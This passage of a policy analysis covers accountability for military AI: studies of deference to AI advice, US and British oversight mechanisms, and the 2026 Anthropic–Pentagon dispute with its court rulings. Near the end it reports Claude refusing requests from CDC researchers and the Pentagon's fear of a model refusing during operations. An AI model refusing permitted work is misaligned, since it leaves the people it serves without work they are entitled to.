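Participants who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after receiving its advice. The chance was 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to defer to AI, which is worrying if senior officials know about it mainly from briefings.

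Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with young, university-educated members of the original sample. In the easier rounds, AI advice led the public group to switch to a wrong answer 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. Those figures include rounds where the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, about 18 per cent of the public group and 8 per cent of the cadets followed it.

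Both groups also kept their first answer in about 45 per cent of the rounds when the AI was right. The researchers count this as algorithm aversion, but it may simply reflect participants' confidence in their own answers. The number of rounds suggests the figure includes people whose first answer already matched the advice, so it probably overstates distrust of the AI.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6). That is sensible if the testing was good, but the Pentagon often relies on suppliers' own benchmarks, so an official may be giving weight to a claim that nobody independent has checked.

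The experiment is only indirect evidence about delay. Participants had seconds to respond and did not have to decide whether to suspend a system, while officials have days and the help of staff. The experiment also tested only whether people follow wrong advice, but officials who delay may do so because the system has raised no alarm and this reassures them.

### The case for waiting

Many warnings turn out to be wrong or harmless. In the model, a 10 per cent chance of harm means that nine pauses in ten prevent nothing. Ten pauses cost 40 and avert one harm worth 100, so they are still worthwhile, but the official is embarrassed nine times for each success. If the chance of harm were 2 per cent, averting the same harm would take 50 pauses and cost 200. An official would be right to refuse those pauses, even though one of the refusals would probably lead to an accident.

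Withdrawing a system can also kill people. GAO, a persistent critic of hasty purchases, points out that every month of delay leaves troops with older and less capable equipment. Hegseth made the general argument in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is reasonable if the new system works well enough to protect the troops who get it sooner, but if it has a serious undiscovered fault, those troops bear the risk that the buyers accepted.

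Returning to an older method may be worse than continuing to use a faulty system. Suppose that when the official in the model pauses the software, staff return to a manual method that has a 7 per cent chance of causing the same harm. Pausing then has an expected loss of 11 (4 for the lost use of the software and 7 for the manual method's mistakes), against 10 for carrying on. The official should therefore keep the software running while engineers repair the fault.

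Few officials have measured both methods, so they can use this argument without knowing whether it is true. To justify continued use, they would need to compare the methods on the same cases, in the conditions that prompted the warning. For targeting software, Kane and Chaudhry propose comparing its accuracy with that of human analysts on classified operational data, and repeating the tests with each new version. They also want experiments on how closely operators check the software at wartime speed, which could test officials' claims that a person will catch the errors.

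In the case of the lorries in the snow, testers could take 200 recent images whose contents they have confirmed by other means. One group of analysts would review them with the model and another without it, under the same time limit. The group with the model might mistake three lorries for launchers and miss five real launchers, while the other group mistakes two lorries and misses 20 launchers. A commander facing missile attacks could then reasonably keep the model in use but require a second source before any strike. If the group with the model mistook 30 lorries instead, the commander would have a strong reason to switch off its launcher labels in snow.

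The commander can wait for the test result if the test is under way and has a set completion date, and a temporary restriction limits the danger. Months without a reported accident would not be an adequate substitute for that result, because a lorry destroyed by mistake may be recorded as a launcher.

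## What can force scrutiny

When officials put off testing for a suspected fault, someone outside the programme may have to insist that they test. Watchdogs, legislatures and inquiries can all apply pressure, but most need a trigger, such as a complaint or a death, and the ministry they are examining often controls the evidence.

### The inspector general's seven-day report

The fastest formal route from the Pentagon to Congress is through the inspector general. *Title 5* of the U.S. Code requires an inspector general who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" to report them immediately to the head of the department. The head then has seven calendar days to send the report to the relevant committees, and may add comments.

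Suppose the analyst who saw fuel lorries labelled as missile launchers complained to the inspector general, who found that the programme office had known for months and that commanders were ordering strikes based on the labels. The complaint would probably qualify, though one about a single wrong label would not. The inspector general decides whether a complaint qualifies, and the seven days start only after that decision. The public might still learn nothing, because an inspector general cannot legally publish classified information.

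An analyst at an intelligence agency can also report an "urgent concern". Under the U.S. Code, this includes a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. A report that a model mistakes lorries for launchers in snow could qualify, but an objection to using AI to find targets would not. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.

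Most findings go through a slower process. An inspector general can recommend that a department restrict or repair a system but cannot order it to. The department has 12 months from the date of a report to complete any action it decides to take on each recommendation. If it misses that deadline, the U.S. Code requires the inspector general to list the matter in every half-yearly report until the department acts. The deadline for the classified Maven report is February 2027. The evaluation of AI policy and the report on language technology both had overdue recommendations when the DoD Inspector General began the follow-up in June 2026.

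### What the defence secretary can stop

The defence secretary can prohibit the inspector general from starting or finishing an inquiry that needs certain kinds of information. The U.S. Code lists sensitive operational plans, intelligence and counterintelligence, some criminal investigations, and anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. An inquiry into targeting software will almost always need at least one of these. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General*, a copy of the law updated on 23 September 2026, still includes this power.

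The US defense secretary can ban an audit by the inspector general if the secretary considers the ban necessary for national security. This power has a legitimate purpose, since an audit team should not spread the details of a coming operation. The inspector general has 30 days to report the ban to the congressional committees, and the secretary then has another 30 to give reasons. The committees may therefore wait two months for an explanation, and they cannot lift the ban themselves.

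The Maven evaluation shows that inspectors can complete an inquiry into targeting software. They can also subpoena witnesses from outside the government, such as a supplier's engineers, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. They have to use other procedures for federal employees.

A president can also remove the inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

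### Tests and approvals before use

A major US weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing. The director of the Pentagon's test office must report to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law does not require the weapon to pass the tests, so the secretary can approve one that did badly, but Congress will have the director's assessment.

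This requirement kept the Pentagon from approving full-rate production of the F-35 fighter until March 2024, years later than planned, because the aircraft had not finished its tests. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered almost 1,000 of them, so the requirement did little to limit the number in service.

The rule works even less well for software, because there is no production line and a supplier can send every user a new version overnight. Programmes that use the Pentagon's faster purchasing route may also avoid some of these tests.

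The deputy secretary can waive the Pentagon's three-official review of autonomous weapons when the military need is urgent. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive that requires the review. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Lawmakers should learn of a weaker rule soon after it takes effect, but they would have to pass a law to reverse it.

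Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing of military AI at universities and federally funded research centres, with a duty to report the results. They suggest MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluations. This would ease the shortage of testers, but the Pentagon would still have to give the testers the software and operational data.

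### Subpoenas, money and audits

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses from the Pentagon, but the majority party normally controls that power. If officials refuse, the committee can ask its chamber to hold them in contempt. Prosecution then depends on the Justice Department, which is part of the same administration. The chamber can sue instead, but this is slow. The House sued in 2012 for documents about Fast and Furious, a failed operation to trace smuggled guns, and settled the case in 2019.

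Legislatures can also force scrutiny by withholding money, which requires no prosecutor. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the Senate's defence bill contains many reporting requirements and limits on travel money that last until officials meet set objectives. The clause about the Minab investigation is one example. Travel money is an attractive target because freezing it does not take equipment away from troops. However, the freeze takes effect only if it becomes law, whereas the Bundestag's budget committee can reject a large German arms contract on its own.

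The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to departments' records and can sue to get them, although the president can exempt foreign intelligence activities from such suits. It cannot order a department to change anything, but by its own count departments carry out roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its recommendations within four years.

That is a good record for a body that cannot compel departments to act, but it measures whether they did what GAO recommended, and doing so may not remove the danger. For example, GAO closed its recommendation on the Pentagon's target database as implemented, but the database's faults remained. Four years is also a long time when suppliers update AI models every few months.

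### Protection for people who report

An inspector general may not reveal the identity of an employee who complains unless the employee consents or the investigation makes it unavoidable. Officials may not punish someone for complaining, and the U.S. Code extends that protection to members of the armed forces. The protection does not cover people who knowingly make false complaints.

A separate military whistleblower law protects service members who report danger, lawbreaking or gross mismanagement to Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command. The four sailors who wrote about the Navy's drone boats in an official report used such a channel. The law generally does not protect service members who go to a newspaper.

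A similar law protects employees of defence contractors. They need to show only that their report contributed to the employer's decision to punish them. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But the law does not cover contractors at intelligence agencies, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, so they have to rely on other protections.

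According to the inspector general's published figures, investigators find reprisal in well under one in ten of the military complaints they close. Many complaints fail early because they do not describe a protected report or an act of punishment, so the low rate does not show that most complainants were wronged and then ignored. It still gives cautious service members a reason to stay silent. Even when investigators find reprisal, the armed service usually decides how to put it right.

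### Britain's inquiries and AI rules

After a serious accident, the British armed forces can hold a service inquiry, which replaced the kind of board that investigated the Chinook crash. The panel can require service personnel to give evidence. Its job is to find out what happened and help prevent it from happening again, not to assign blame, so people have less reason to hide mistakes. But the panel works within the Ministry of Defence, which decides how much of the report to publish.

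The National Audit Office is independent of the ministry. It chooses what to examine and has a legal right to documents, but it may not question the merits of government policy. For example, it could ask whether the ministry tested a targeting system properly, but not whether Britain should have one. Its reports usually go to the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which can question officials in public. In the Chinook case, that committee criticised the ministry severely but could not get the full record.

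A statutory public inquiry has much stronger powers. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, its chair can compel witnesses and documents from the ministry and companies. But only a minister can set up the inquiry, and the minister also writes its terms of reference and can restrict what it publishes or end it. The Chinook families want such an inquiry, but the government, whose own department it would investigate, has refused.

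The ministry's AI rules, JSP 936, published in November 2024, apply before an accident happens. They require each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams to assess a system's risks throughout its life. More senior people must approve higher risks. This should give a tester a named person to warn, which Pentagon testers often lack. But JSP 936 is internal policy, so the ministry can change it without asking Parliament, and outsiders have no right to see the assessments. Britain's main whistleblowing law also does not cover members of the armed forces.

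### Mandatory incident reports

Military accident rules usually apply after a death, an injury or damage, so a model that mislabels lorries as launchers may not trigger them until someone fires at one. An AI incident rule could require a report as soon as a system behaves dangerously, as civil aviation rules do for near-accidents.

Civilian rules on reporting AI failures largely leave out the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but it excludes systems used only for military purposes. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law focuses on catastrophic risks and does not give the state general information about how the Pentagon uses a model. A 2024 bill in the US House would have required the standards institute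 NIST to add AI flaws to its database of software vulnerabilities, but it expired at the end of that Congress.

The main objection to a military reporting rule is that it could produce far too many reports. If Maven still identifies objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, as it did in 2024, a unit that checks 1,000 identifications a day would have to report 400 errors a day. A narrower rule could cover errors that get past a human reviewer and sudden drops in accuracy after an update. It would also cover the drone boat that capsized its towboat, because nobody on the scene could stop the drone boat.

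Operators' reports should go to an office outside the programme, which could notice when units in two countries have the same problem. The reports could stay classified, with numbers and broad categories going to Congress. But commanders might use the reports to punish operators, who would then stop filing them.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI whistleblower bill in May 2025. It would protect employees of AI companies who report security vulnerabilities or failures to deal with a serious danger, and let them complain to the Labor Department and then go to court. Like the pending defence bills, it will expire with the current Congress unless it becomes law first. The bill would help an engineer who works on a general-purpose model and has no defence contract. It would add less for people at defence suppliers, who already have some protection, and it would not protect soldiers who use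 the model.

### Anthropic's warning about its own model

The company that trains a model may know its weaknesses better than any customer. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publicly warned that its technology was not reliable enough for some military uses. The dispute that followed concerned both that warning and whether a supplier may limit how the Pentagon uses its product.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept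 these two prohibitions.

Anthropic's argument on autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how serious a mistake could be. He said he based this judgement on how the company had trained and tested the model. Language models can act in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

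Anthropic was in a position to know whether its warning was right, and the Pentagon could have checked by running Claude through simulated engagements. But the warning concerned a possible future use, not a fault in service. Amodei's public statement of 26 February gave no error rates, such as how often Claude would attack the wrong target, and no standard Claude would have to meet.

Anthropic's objection to surveillance relied less on reliability. It did worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than a user intended. But it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", objections that a more accurate model would not resolve.

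### Who sets the terms

The Pentagon does not appear to have argued that Claude was ready for autonomous weapons. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the company's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. He objected that a supplier should not have a veto over the military.

There are good reasons for that position. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive, and Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The department feared that people could die if the model refused a request during an operation.

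Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract, and the company could not see how Claude was used or enforce the limits through the software. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that leaving such policy decisions to companies is problematic. But they think the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim that it alone should decide how to use these tools. Whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons is a separate question from who should make that decision and whether a company may refuse to sell it for that purpose.

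### The designation and two court rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened otherwise to declare it a supply chain risk or use an emergency production law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. That day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out, so Claude was still in use when the war against Iran began the next day.

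The department issued the formal designation on 3 March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. They reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate it |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
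| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The Pentagon's procedural errors | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling instead of rejecting it, because the two laws define the risk differently. The courts disagreed, however, about the Pentagon's motive.

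The two courts also read the evidence of risk differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court found the Pentagon's fear reasonable partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic had asserted that a possible operation would break its terms. The California court's order gives a milder account of both incidents. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other incident, an executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

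The government first claimed that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war. It later dropped the claim that the company could manipulate the military version after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply new versions. This concern is reasonable because training shapes what a model refuses to do even if nobody changes it afterwards. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and the California court found no explanation in the government's record of why those tests would miss the problem. Tests can find common refusals much more easily than rare ones.

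At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had argued that Claude was too unreliable for use in autonomous weapons, while the government argued that its unpredictability was a reason to exclude it from the Pentagon's supply chain altogether. Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

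Both rulings stood in late November. The California injunction blocks one designation, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

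### What other suppliers may learn

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 also requires the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit what it can do with their technology. Kane and Chaudhry object that this rewards suppliers for imposing fewer constraints while the department cannot verify what they deliver. A supplier that knows of a serious weakness might now say little about it.

The appeals court's majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. If that is right, a supplier can still report a weakness and leave the decision to the department. Contracts could require suppliers to hand over failed tests and known errors without giving them a veto. The Pentagon would need its own testers to check the reports, because a supplier could otherwise disclose trivial faults and leave out expensive ones.

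Suppliers also have a limited view of how their systems are used, which restricts what they can report. Anthropic has no access to the Pentagon's prompts, so it could warn that Claude makes a certain kind of mistake but not that a unit was relying on an output with that mistake. Microsoft's view was similarly limited in Israel, where it switched off some services on the basis of its own business records. The user and the supplier each hold part of the evidence, and an incident report that reached both would help combine it.

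### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Trigger | Power | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspector general's urgent report | A particularly serious problem | Reaches Congress within seven days of going to the secretary | The inspector general must first learn of the problem and judge it serious |
| Other US inspector general inquiries | A complaint or the office's own choice | Can get records and subpoena outside witnesses | The secretary can stop some inquiries; recommendations do not bind |
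| US operational testing law | A decision to go beyond low-rate production | Requires completed tests and a report to Congress | A poor result does not block purchase; much software falls outside |
| US autonomous weapons review | Development or fielding of certain weapons | Senior officials can refuse approval | The Pentagon can waive or rewrite it |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee's decision | Demands documents and testimony | Needs the majority; enforcement is slow |
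| Withheld US funds | A law | Freezes money until officials comply | Officials may accept the loss |
| GAO audit | A request from Congress, a legal duty or GAO's own choice | Right to records; public recommendations | Cannot order changes; limits on intelligence records |
| US whistleblower laws | A protected report, followed by punishment | Investigation and possible remedy | Few military complaints succeed |
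| British service inquiry | A serious accident or other incident | Requires evidence from service personnel | Works within the ministry |
| British National Audit Office | The auditor's own choice | Right to documents; reports to Parliament | Cannot question policy or order changes |
| British statutory public inquiry | A minister's decision | Compels witnesses and documents | A minister can refuse, limit or end it |
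| British military AI rules | Development or use of an AI system | Require risk assessment and senior approval | Internal policy that outsiders cannot enforce |
| Mandatory military AI incident reports (proposed) | A dangerous error, even without injury | Would alert an office outside the programme | Too many reports, or too few if operators fear punishment |
| Supplier's warning | The supplier finds a weakness | Can inform the ministry or refuse to supply | May lose the contract; often cannot see how the military uses the system |
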